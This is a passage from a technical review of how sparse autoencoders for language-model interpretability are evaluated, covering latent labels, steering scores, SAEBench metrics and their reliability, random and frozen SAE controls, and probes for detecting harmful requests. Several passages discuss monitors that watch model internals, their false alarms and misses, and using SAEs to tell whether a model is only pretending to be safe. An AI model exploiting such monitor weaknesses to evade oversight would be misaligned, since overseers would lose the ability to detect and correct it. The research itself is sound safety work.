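Some labels have the opposite fault and name a concept that is usually absent when the latent fires. Researchers often name a latent after the texts that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post by someone who had also trained SAEs, objects that these texts may be unusual. Its main example is the latent that Templeton and colleagues named after the Golden Gate Bridge. According to the post, the name fits only when the latent fires very strongly, which is less than 10% of the time it is active, and the bridge is irrelevant to the median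 text that activates it. The 10% is a guess from a graph, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact figure.

This matters little for steering, because engineers usually clamp a latent at a very high strength, where the name does fit. It is a serious problem for monitoring. The post gives the example of shutting down an AI whenever a "code error" latent fires. The latent also fires weakly on plenty of code without errors, so there would be too many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

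One commenter replied that weak activations also affect the model's predictions less, and suggested weighting each activation by its strength when judging whether a label fits. That seems fair for explanation, where the aim is to describe what drives the model. But an engineer building a monitor has to choose a threshold, and weak activations will then count as either alarms or misses.

### Input latents and output latents

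A latent can also detect a concept well and be useless for producing it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave latents two scores to separate these abilities. Both start from a list of the 20 tokens that the latent's direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's output. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the latent which are also on this list. For the output score, they amplified the latent while the model read the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured how much this favoured the listed tokens:

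$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

Here *p* is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, *r* is that token's rank among all tokens, and |*V*| is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary.

They scored 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in total. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed. Latents in the layers between tended to score low on both. A few latents scored high on both, but they seemed less suitable for steering. For example, amplifying one for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

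One latent from an early layer responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it didn't steer the model usefully, and at high strength the model only repeated "school", as though continuing from "primary". A latent from a late layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it to a suitable strength made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

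The output score helps in choosing latents for steering. On AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, Arad and colleagues dropped latents with low output scores and got average scores roughly three times those that earlier researchers had reported for SAEs. But their rerun without filtering also beat the earlier figures, and filtering raised that rerun's average by 86% in one layer and 21% in another. Each concept in the benchmark is paired with one latent, so the higher average also seems to cover fewer concepts. Filtering would not help an engineer steer toward a concept whose latent has a low output score.

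Both scores depend on a list of tokens, so they are narrower than their names suggest. The "hair" latent might well respond to something a person could describe, such as words that often come before "hair", and still get an input score of 0. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a latent can have a coherent effect without always favouring the same output tokens. Arad and colleagues therefore show that the latents that respond to a word usually aren't the ones that make the model produce it, but this doesn't mean that interpretable latents are generally bad for steering.

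Other comparisons suggest that interpretability and steering are only loosely related. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares whole SAEs and reports a rank correlation of about 0.30 between how interpretable they are and how well they steer. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The relationship was strongest for very sparse SAEs and sometimes reversed when more latents were active. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, the latents whose activity is most closely associated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it.

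The same gap appears without SAEs. In an experiment described in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), removing directions that predict a concept but have little effect on the model's output improved median steering by 29% and reduced accuracy at detecting the concept by only 3%. The removed directions carried a little information useful for monitoring but interfered with steering.

Success at steering doesn't establish feature recovery either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of a direction that reliably makes a model refuse requests. Such a direction gives engineers a way to control refusal. They would need further evidence to claim that the model itself represents refusal with that direction, for example that the direction also works on other kinds of input and combines properly with the model's other computations.

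### Would a complete decomposition serve every purpose?

A defender of Bricken and colleagues could reply that these failures come from imperfect SAEs. With a complete and accurate decomposition, an engineer could monitor a feature by reading its latent and steer it by changing the latent's strength. Researchers could trace circuits between features and find unknown concepts by reading the list. Absorption fits this view quite well, because in the artificial data all four features were there to find, and the SAE was at fault. But the argument needs four premises:

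1. The model has one correct list of features.
2. An SAE can find them all, with a separate latent for each that fires exactly when the feature is present.
3. Whatever people want to monitor or steer corresponds to one of these features, or to a known combination of a few.
4. Changing a feature's strength has a predictable effect in any context.

Even a perfect SAE might find features that don't match people's concepts. Each company decides what counts as a harmful request, and a model may have no single feature for it. If the concept is spread across hundreds of features, somebody has to work out how to combine them, most likely by training a classifier on labelled examples.

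A perfect list of features would not make the effects of steering predictable either. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* reports that interventions mainly promote outputs that the context already supports, and that the directions that promote a concept vary substantially between contexts. The list might help researchers explain this variation, but they would still have to study how the rest of the model uses each feature.

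Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025) tested whether SAEs find one correct list of units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units cannot be broken into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they trained SAEs of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If a moved latent repeats what the smaller SAE already represents, the reconstruction gets worse because the same information is counted twice. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE was missing something. Many latents improved the reconstruction. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in an SAE with 768, and the smaller SAE reconstructed texts where that latent fired especially poorly.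 The researchers found new latents like this at each increase in size they tested, up to 12,288 latents.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a rougher check on Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues had listed 22 safety-related latents for their SAE with 1 million latents. The paper's author found related latents for only 7 of these in the list for their SAE with 34 million. The lists may be incomplete, and one commenter was 80% confident that searching the full SAE would turn up at least some of the others. Still, an engineer who wants a latent for a particular danger can't assume that a larger SAE will have one.

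To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" represented each of 49,152 latents as a combination of simpler units, using an average of four of the 2,304 available. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, German, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's units, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

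These results count against the idea that SAEs find atomic units, but they leave some doubt about the Einstein latent. The units accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* also argues that the angles between related features encode how they are related. If so, a model with a genuine Einstein feature would probably place it near its features for scientists and Germany, and a meta-SAE could break that feature down in the same way. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

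They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. In one of their examples, a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The larger SAE gives a shorter explanation of any picture with one of these shapes. But an engineer who wanted to detect blue would have to watch three latents instead of one, and none of them would properly cover a blue hexagon. Amplifying "blue square" to make the model write about blue things would also make it write about squares.

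## What do the standard scores measure, and how reliably?

People who design new kinds of SAE usually have no single task in mind, so they compare designs on general scores. Chanin calls *SAEBench*, a collection of eight metrics, the de facto standard. *SAEBench* trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 1,000. All were trained on the same data in the same order so that the designs could be compared directly.

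One of the eight metrics measures feature absorption. Another measures unlearning by suppressing latents that fire on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia articles, then checking whether the model gets worse at questions about dangerous biology without losing other knowledge.

### Reconstruction

The raw reconstruction error depends on how large the activations are, so researchers often report explained variance instead:

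$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The score is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average. Reconstruction usually improves when more latents are active, so researchers plot this score against L0 and prefer the design that reconstructs better at the same L0.

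A small error can still matter a great deal to the model, so they also measure the loss recovered, as Bricken and colleagues did:

$$\frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss at predicting the next token, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when it runs on the rebuilt activations, and $H_0$ is its loss when the activations are all zero. If these are 3.0, 3.35 and 10, the SAE recovers 6.65/7, or 95%, even though the model's perplexity rises from about 20 to about 28.5. The score is high because setting a whole layer to zero increases the loss so much.

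Poor reconstruction is a problem for explanation and circuit discovery, but good reconstruction is much weaker evidence that an SAE is useful for either. *SAEBench* gives the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1, which could use a separate latent for every activation and reconstruct them all perfectly without providing any insight.

SAEs can explain about the same share of variance while recovering very different numbers of the features the activations were made from. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found this when testing the usual assumption that a few latents can reconstruct an activation well only if they match the parts it was made from. It used artificial activations with 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions, or 32 features per dimension, compared with two in Conjecture's earlier test. About 20 features were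 active at once, and some were much more common than others. Four current SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the planted features, while the other three designs recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible, but the other three designs recovered almost none. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real model, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder.

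### Labels and probes

*SAEBench*'s version of automated interpretation samples 1,000 latents from an SAE. For each one, a language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages activate the latent. Two of these are the passages that activate it most strongly, two are other activating passages (with stronger ones more likely to be chosen), and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions.

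This score is mainly relevant to explanation, because it rests on the assumption that people understand a latent if its description predicts when it fires. It is also rather generous. If the latent doesn't fire on the random passages, a judge that always predicted "no activation" would be right on ten of the 14 passages and score 0.71. A description that fitted the two strongest passages but neither of the other two could score 0.86. Chanin measured an average of 0.84 for a standard Gemma Scope SAE. The score would therefore hardly drop if a label fitted only the strongest activations, which was the complaint about the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

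Sparse probing starts from a concept instead of a latent. For a concept such as "this text is in French", *SAEBench* averages each latent's strength over a text and finds the *k* latents whose averages differ most between French and other texts. It then trains a simple classifier on those latents alone and measures its accuracy on new texts. *SAEBench* has 35 such tasks from five datasets and sets *k* to 1, 2 or 5. A later variant, sae-probes, has 113.

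High accuracy with one latent suggests that the SAE has a latent dedicated to the concept, which would be useful for monitoring. But the classifier learns its own threshold, so a latent that also fires weakly on many other texts loses little accuracy. At least a fifth of the examples in each task are positive, so a latent that would raise far too many false alarms when monitoring for rare events could still score well. The tasks also cover only labelled concepts, so they involve a small fraction of an SAE's latents.

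### Removing and editing concepts

*SAEBench* has three tests of whether researchers can change one concept without affecting others. The first, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a deliberately biased classifier. To build one, *SAEBench* takes short biographies and trains a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, but every professor in the training set is male and every nurse is female. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The test then sets the *N* latents most relevant to gender to zero and measures accuracy on a balanced set of biographies:

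$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the latents are removed, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the profession. If these are 62%, 77% and 92%, removing the latents has closed half the gap between $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{oracle}}$, so the score is 0.5.

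Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists, with a probe for each. It zeroes the *N* latents most relevant to one class and compares the damage to that class's probe with the damage to the others:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

$A_j$ is the normal accuracy of the probe for class *j*, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the latents for class *i* are set to zero. If zeroing each class's latents lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by 30 percentage points and that of the other probes by 5 on average, the score is 0.25.

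Both tests assume that a good SAE keeps all of a concept in a few latents and keeps other concepts out of them. This matters for steering and for circuit discovery, where people want to know which latents carry which information. But both tests measure the effect on a trained probe, so neither shows whether the language model itself would behave differently.

RAVEL tests the model's behaviour. Suppose a model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France". The test copies the strengths of some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then checks whether the model now puts Paris in Japan while still stating that Parisians speak French. The first result counts towards a "cause" score and the second towards an "isolation" score, and the final score is their average. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, with 0 for cause and 1 for isolation. The test is close to what an engineer would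 want from steering, but it covers only facts about cities and Nobel laureates, and *SAEBench* trains the selection of latents on 7,000 examples.

### Better scores on one test, worse on another

*SAEBench* concludes that gains on the traditional scores don't reliably lead to gains on the more practical ones. Its main example is the Matryoshka SAE, which reconstructs each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include the first. At a typical L0, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed somewhat worse than TopK SAEs but did best on absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Two other designs also ranked in opposite orders on loss recovered and absorption.

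Size had mixed effects too. As SAEs grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, they recovered more loss and got better interpretability scores. But absorption got worse (only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs), and most designs did worse on SCR. One suspected cause is that larger SAEs spread a concept over more latents. The best L0 also depended on the score. Sparser SAEs were often easier to interpret, but TPP and RAVEL scores were best with more than 400 latents active.

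This is good evidence that someone who picks an SAE by its reconstruction may get a worse one for another purpose. It is weaker evidence about practical use, because most of the "practical" scores are themselves stand-ins. Unlearning is perhaps the closest to a real task, but Gemma 2 2B had enough knowledge for only one of the available unlearning tests. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR didn't appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents professions and similar concepts less well.

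*SAEBench* does not combine its metrics into one number, on the grounds that users have different priorities and any weighting would be arbitrary. This makes sense if the scores measure different things. But noise can also lower the agreement between scores, and the original results can't show whether low agreement comes from noise or from differences in what the scores measure.

### Running the same test again

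Chanin, who had worked on *SAEBench*, audited its scores in May 2026. The audit covers sparse probing, sae-probes, SCR, TPP, automated interpretation and RAVEL. Chanin first checked reliability by running each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the runs came from the test.

Now suppose a researcher tests two SAEs once each and one scores higher. If a single score has standard deviation σ, the difference between two scores has standard deviation √2 σ. Chanin estimated σ from only five runs, so the threshold for 95% confidence uses a *t*-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose critical value is 2.78:

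$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

Here *s* is the estimated standard deviation. For sparse probing with five latents it was 0.003, so two SAEs' scores must differ by about 0.012 before the difference is meaningful. Scores of 0.852 and 0.860, for example, would be too close.

Most of the tests did well on this check. The smallest reliable difference in score was 0.008 for sae-probes with five latents, 0.016 for automated interpretation and 0.004 for RAVEL's combined score. SCR was noisier, at 0.031 when the test zeroed 10 latents and 0.086 when it zeroed 500. TPP with 10 latents was too noisy to be useful. Its average score was 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference, about 0.039, was larger than the score itself.

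Researchers can lower these thresholds by averaging several runs. Chanin's formula gives about 2.3*s* for three runs of each SAE and 1.5*s* for five. The audit gives 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, which don't follow from the formula and would make small differences look more reliable than they are. The noise varied by up to a factor of two between SAEs, so any threshold from one SAE is only a rough guide.

### Telling SAEs apart

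A precise score may still be useless for comparing SAEs if they all get about the same result. Chanin trained four very different SAEs, tested them at 28 points during training, and divided the spread between the four SAEs on each score by how much that score fluctuated during a single training run. This ratio was 14 for reconstruction error and between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, but only 1.8 for automated interpretation. It was 1.0 or lower for RAVEL's "cause" and "isolation" parts, measured separately, so a researcher who used either part to compare these SAEs at one point in training would pick a winner more or less at random.

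SCR and TPP scores often fell as training went on. Both declined for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were zeroed, and SCR also declined for two of the four at its standard setting of 10 latents. We can't tell from the decline alone whether the scores or the SAEs were getting worse. Chanin regards it as a clear failure of the scores, since training is supposed to improve an SAE, but absorption shows that an SAE could in principle get worse at separating concepts while its loss improves.

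Researchers who propose a new design usually compare it with a similar one, so Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting. Chanin trained each variant three times with different random seeds, then worked out how much of the variation in each score came from the setting, the seed, and fluctuations during training.

Of the 34 scores, counting each metric at each of its settings, only seven clearly separated the variants, meaning that the choice of variant accounted for more than a fifth of the variation. These were three closely related measures of reconstruction, the share of latents that ever fire, sae-probes with one latent and with five, and RAVEL's combined score. Fourteen of the other 27 were SCR and TPP at different settings, so the count makes the collection look somewhat worse than it is. Even among the seven, the best variant depended on the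 score. In each of the three sets of training runs, one variant reconstructed best and another did best on sae-probes with five latents.

Chanin also checked whether the scores ranked the SAEs in the same order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 when there is no relationship. The average correlation between scores was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Sparse probing with one latent even correlated negatively (−0.4) with sparse probing with ten.

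If the scores are all meant to measure quality, this is a failure of convergent validity in Campbell and Fiske's terms. But each ranking contained only four SAEs, and if the similar ones were about equally good, even excellent tests would rank them almost at random. The result is therefore better evidence about how researchers use the scores than about whether the scores are valid. A small gain on one of these scores, from one training run, is little reason to prefer a design.

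### Checking the scores against planted features

Chanin used SynthSAEBench, a source of artificial activations developed with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, to test whether the scores track feature recovery. The data has 16,384 planted features, some far more common than others. About two-thirds belong to trees in which a specific feature occurs only with a more general one, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five designs and seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, so it could track at most a quarter of the features.

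With the features known, there are two ways to measure success. One pairs each latent with a different planted feature and averages the similarity of their directions. Unlike Conjecture's score, it doesn't let one latent count as the match for several features. The other measures, by F1, whether each latent fires when its feature is present. Chanin built artificial versions of three tests and calculated how well their rankings of the 35 SAEs agreed with each measure:

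| Test | Agreement with direction match | Agreement with firing match |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR, 10 latents | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | +0.60 | −0.49 |

The sparse probing figures are for tasks that involve detecting one planted feature. On tasks that combine two or three features, sparse probing's agreement with direction match was +0.48 with one latent and +0.87 with 16. Chanin counts a test as successful if it agrees with either measure, and sparse probing does well by that standard. But its scores can bunch near the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, though their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

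The right measure depends on the purpose. A monitor needs a latent that fires at the right times. For single features, sparse probing scores agreed only weakly or not at all with the measure of whether a latent does this, even though sparse probing looks like the most relevant test for monitoring. The mismatch makes sense because the probe can use a threshold that ignores a latent's unwanted weak activations.

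SCR with 10 latents failed another check, despite its respectable result in the table. Chanin built a perfect SAE by copying the planted directions and strengths, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When Chanin changed how often the planted features occurred or how much their strengths varied, SCR's agreement with direction match ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. TPP with 10 latents showed no agreement, and oddly did better on features that the SAEs were too small to track.

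The same audit offers partial support for TPP, whose agreement with direction match was between +0.65 and +0.77 on the three altered versions of the data. But each figure comes from only nine SAEs, including three that Chanin had deliberately broken and one perfect one, so the figures show at most that TPP can distinguish a working SAE from a broken one. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both SCR and TPP.

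Chanin couldn't check automated interpretation or RAVEL this way because the artificial data contains no language and there is no model to edit. The main score for explanation therefore remains untested against known features.

### Shuffled directions

Chanin also damaged a Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. The first version shuffled the latents' directions but left their firing unchanged, so the "French" latent might add the direction for "about law". The second used random weights, with thresholds adjusted to keep L0 the same.

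| Test | Original | Directions shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

An SAE with shuffled directions would be useless for steering, since changing a latent would add something unrelated to its label, and it could not reconstruct its input sensibly. Its probing and interpretability scores were unchanged because those tests depend only on when latents fire. Its scores dropped sharply, as they should, on SCR and TPP, the two tests that Chanin tells researchers to avoid.

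So SCR and TPP can detect a fault that would ruin steering, even though they are much less reliable than the most reliable scores, which miss it. Dropping SCR and TPP may still be the right decision, given how badly they rank working SAEs. But researchers who want SAEs for steering would then have to rely on RAVEL, a test about cities and Nobel laureates, because it is the only other one of the six tests that depends on the latents' directions.

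The SAE with random weights still reached 74% accuracy on sparse probing. The original SAE's 86% is therefore only about 11 percentage points above the random version, a much smaller gain than its margin over random guessing.

### SAEs trained on untrained models

A language model with random weights hasn't learned anything, so we might expect the latents of an SAE trained on it to be much harder to interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on both the normal models and copies with randomized weights. As a further control, they gave a normal model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that its input carried no information about the text.

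One study measured the interpretability of SAE latents from normal and random models by highlighting words in a passage and asking a language model whether those were the words that activated the latent. The two kinds of model got similar scores, and both did far better than the control. Several standard measures of SAE quality were also broadly similar for the two.

One possible reason is that a random network can preserve sparse structure already in the text. Suppose the input is a sum of a few feature directions, *x* = *Dz*, where *D* holds the directions and *z* their strengths. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions change, but the same few strengths describe the result, so there is still sparse structure for an SAE to find. Heap and colleagues also consider that random networks may add sparse structure of their own, and do not settle which explanation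 is right.

However, latents in random models tended to respond to one word or a handful of words at every layer, while those in normal models became less tied to particular words in later layers. This agrees with what Bricken and colleagues saw in their model with shuffled weights. A latent that responds only to the word "cat" is easy to describe, so it gets a high interpretability score, but it reveals nothing about what a network has learned.

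*SAEBench* repeated the comparison on a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Interpretability scores were again close, with the normal model slightly ahead. But SAEs from the normal model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, where the random model's SAEs were no better than the raw activations. TPP scores were higher for the random model, but *SAEBench* cautions against reading much into this because probes on that model were less accurate to begin with. The similar interpretability scores seem to reflect a weakness in that test, since other tests gave different scores for the two models.

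### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. They trained three partly frozen versions. The first kept its latents' directions fixed at random values, and the second let each direction move only a little from its random start. The third kept its encoder weights fixed at random values, so training could change only the directions and the thresholds at which latents fire.

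The paper's main finding is that frozen SAEs nearly match normal ones. Frozen SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, a test of causal editing. The interpretation test used equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, so guessing would score 0.5 and 0.87 is high.

But no single frozen SAE achieved all of these results. The detailed scores for one design, on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, show how they differ:

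| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The SAE that tied with normal SAEs on editing was well behind them on probing, and a different one nearly tied on probing but was far behind on editing. In the paper's statistical tests, across three layers in two models, normal SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the SAEs performed equally well.

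The SAE with nearly fixed directions is also less random than its name suggests. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows it to turn by about 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but it can still learn a lot. If a feature is perpendicular to the random start, a direction made of 0.8 parts start and 0.6 parts feature satisfies the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

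Chanin's shuffled SAE helps explain the other near-ties. Probing and automated interpretation depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder can still learn when the directions are frozen. The SAE with fixed encoder weights is the fairer control for these tests, and it did worse. It scored 0.64 on probing with one latent, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

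The editing test can be uninformative in later layers. At layer 19 of the same model, all the SAEs, normal and frozen, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which is about what an edit with no effect would score, so the tie is not evidence that the two kinds are equally good.

Korznikov and colleagues discuss the objection that features may be spread over groups of latents, so tests of individual latents miss what training has achieved. They reply that normal SAEs had only a modest lead even when a probe could use five latents. But in the table, the lead over the best frozen SAE grows from 0.03 with one latent to 0.05 with five, which gives the objection some support.

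If an SAE with mostly random directions can score about as well as a normal one on probing or editing, a good score on those tests can't establish that an SAE has recovered the model's features. The similar scores could mean that normal SAEs haven't recovered the features either, or that the tests don't detect the ones they have recovered, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. The large differences in explained variance do show that training the frozen parts matters. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the evaluations, not as a verdict on SAEs.

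An engineer who only wants to edit the model could interpret the same tie differently. If RAVEL measures editing well, its score measures what the engineer wants, whether or not the directions are the model's own. The tie would then mean that this kind of editing doesn't require fully learned directions.

### Agreement between training runs

Circuit discovery is more demanding because it requires the latents to stay the same across training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed and, according to Chanin, found that only about 30% of the latents were shared.

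This percentage isn't comparable to the median correlation of 0.72 that Bricken and colleagues found between latents from two different models. A median correlation describes how similar the closest matches are, while a percentage of shared latents depends on how close a match has to be to count.

The team at Conjecture had hoped to use agreement between dictionaries as a sign that both were right. Disagreement is harder to interpret. If a model has millions of features and an SAE has room for only a fraction of them, two SAEs could find different ones and both be correct. Leask and colleagues' finding that larger SAEs keep adding new latents fits this explanation. But two SAEs could divide the same information in different ways. For example, one may have separate latents for colours and shapes, while the other has a latent for each combination. Then there may be no fact about which set is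 the model's own.

The scores in *SAEBench* wouldn't reveal such disagreement, since each test is run on one SAE at a time. Two SAEs with fixed random directions and different seeds would share practically no directions, yet could score nearly the same on every test.

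## What do the monitoring and steering results show about sparse autoencoders?

Researchers can also evaluate SAEs by comparing them with other methods on downstream tasks, which are tasks people can describe and score without mentioning interpretability. In 2025 several teams did this for monitoring and steering. SAEs mostly did worse than simpler methods, but researchers disagree about what that shows.

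### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had put a lot of work into SAEs but weren't sure that models have a true set of features to find. They thought SAEs could still be valuable, for instance by helping researchers tell whether a model is only pretending to be safe. But they argued that if SAEs were ever going to help with goals that ambitious, SAEs should already make something new possible.

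They chose to test the detection of harmful requests. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused. They expected an ordinary linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar ones. An ordinary probe is "dense", meaning it uses every number in the activation, so it can easily fit accidental patterns in its training data. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and the SAE has a latent for each, then a probe that uses only those latents would have less opportunity to fit accidental patterns.

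The team used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for testing under changed conditions. The test prompts came from other collections and included new ways of disguising harmful requests, as well as new harmless requests that contained harmful-looking text. The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. AUROC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect probe.

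The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the changed set. Probes that used a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the changed set, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

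The public Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat replies, so the team fine-tuned them on chat data to test whether the problem lay in the SAEs themselves. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe, although the best single latent came close in some cases. Several variations on the fine-tuning made no significant difference, possibly because the experiment was too noisy to detect one.

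Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of each activation, rather than on only a few latents. On familiar prompts, these probes scored only about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations, but on the changed set they scored 0.048 lower (0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE). If these are AUROC figures, like the others, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. So the SAE had discarded information that the probe needed mainly for the changed prompts.

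The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs in one respect. While preparing the data, the team noticed that an SAE latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the probes, so an SAE contributed to the dense probe's success on the changed set. The team thought they could plausibly have found these differences by simpler means, given more time.

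### Adding SAE probes to a toolkit

Detecting harmful intent might be a bad task for SAEs, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page and whether one statement follows logically from another. They used Gemma 2 9B for their main results and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

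Their SAE probes chose latents in much the same way as *SAEBench*'s sparse probing, but used 16 or 128 of them. The baselines were five standard classifiers that worked directly on the activations, including logistic regression, which is the usual kind of linear probe. The researchers wanted to know whether someone who already had these five would gain anything from also having SAE probes. They called this test the "quiver of arrows":

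$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(m_{B \cup S}) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(m_B)$$

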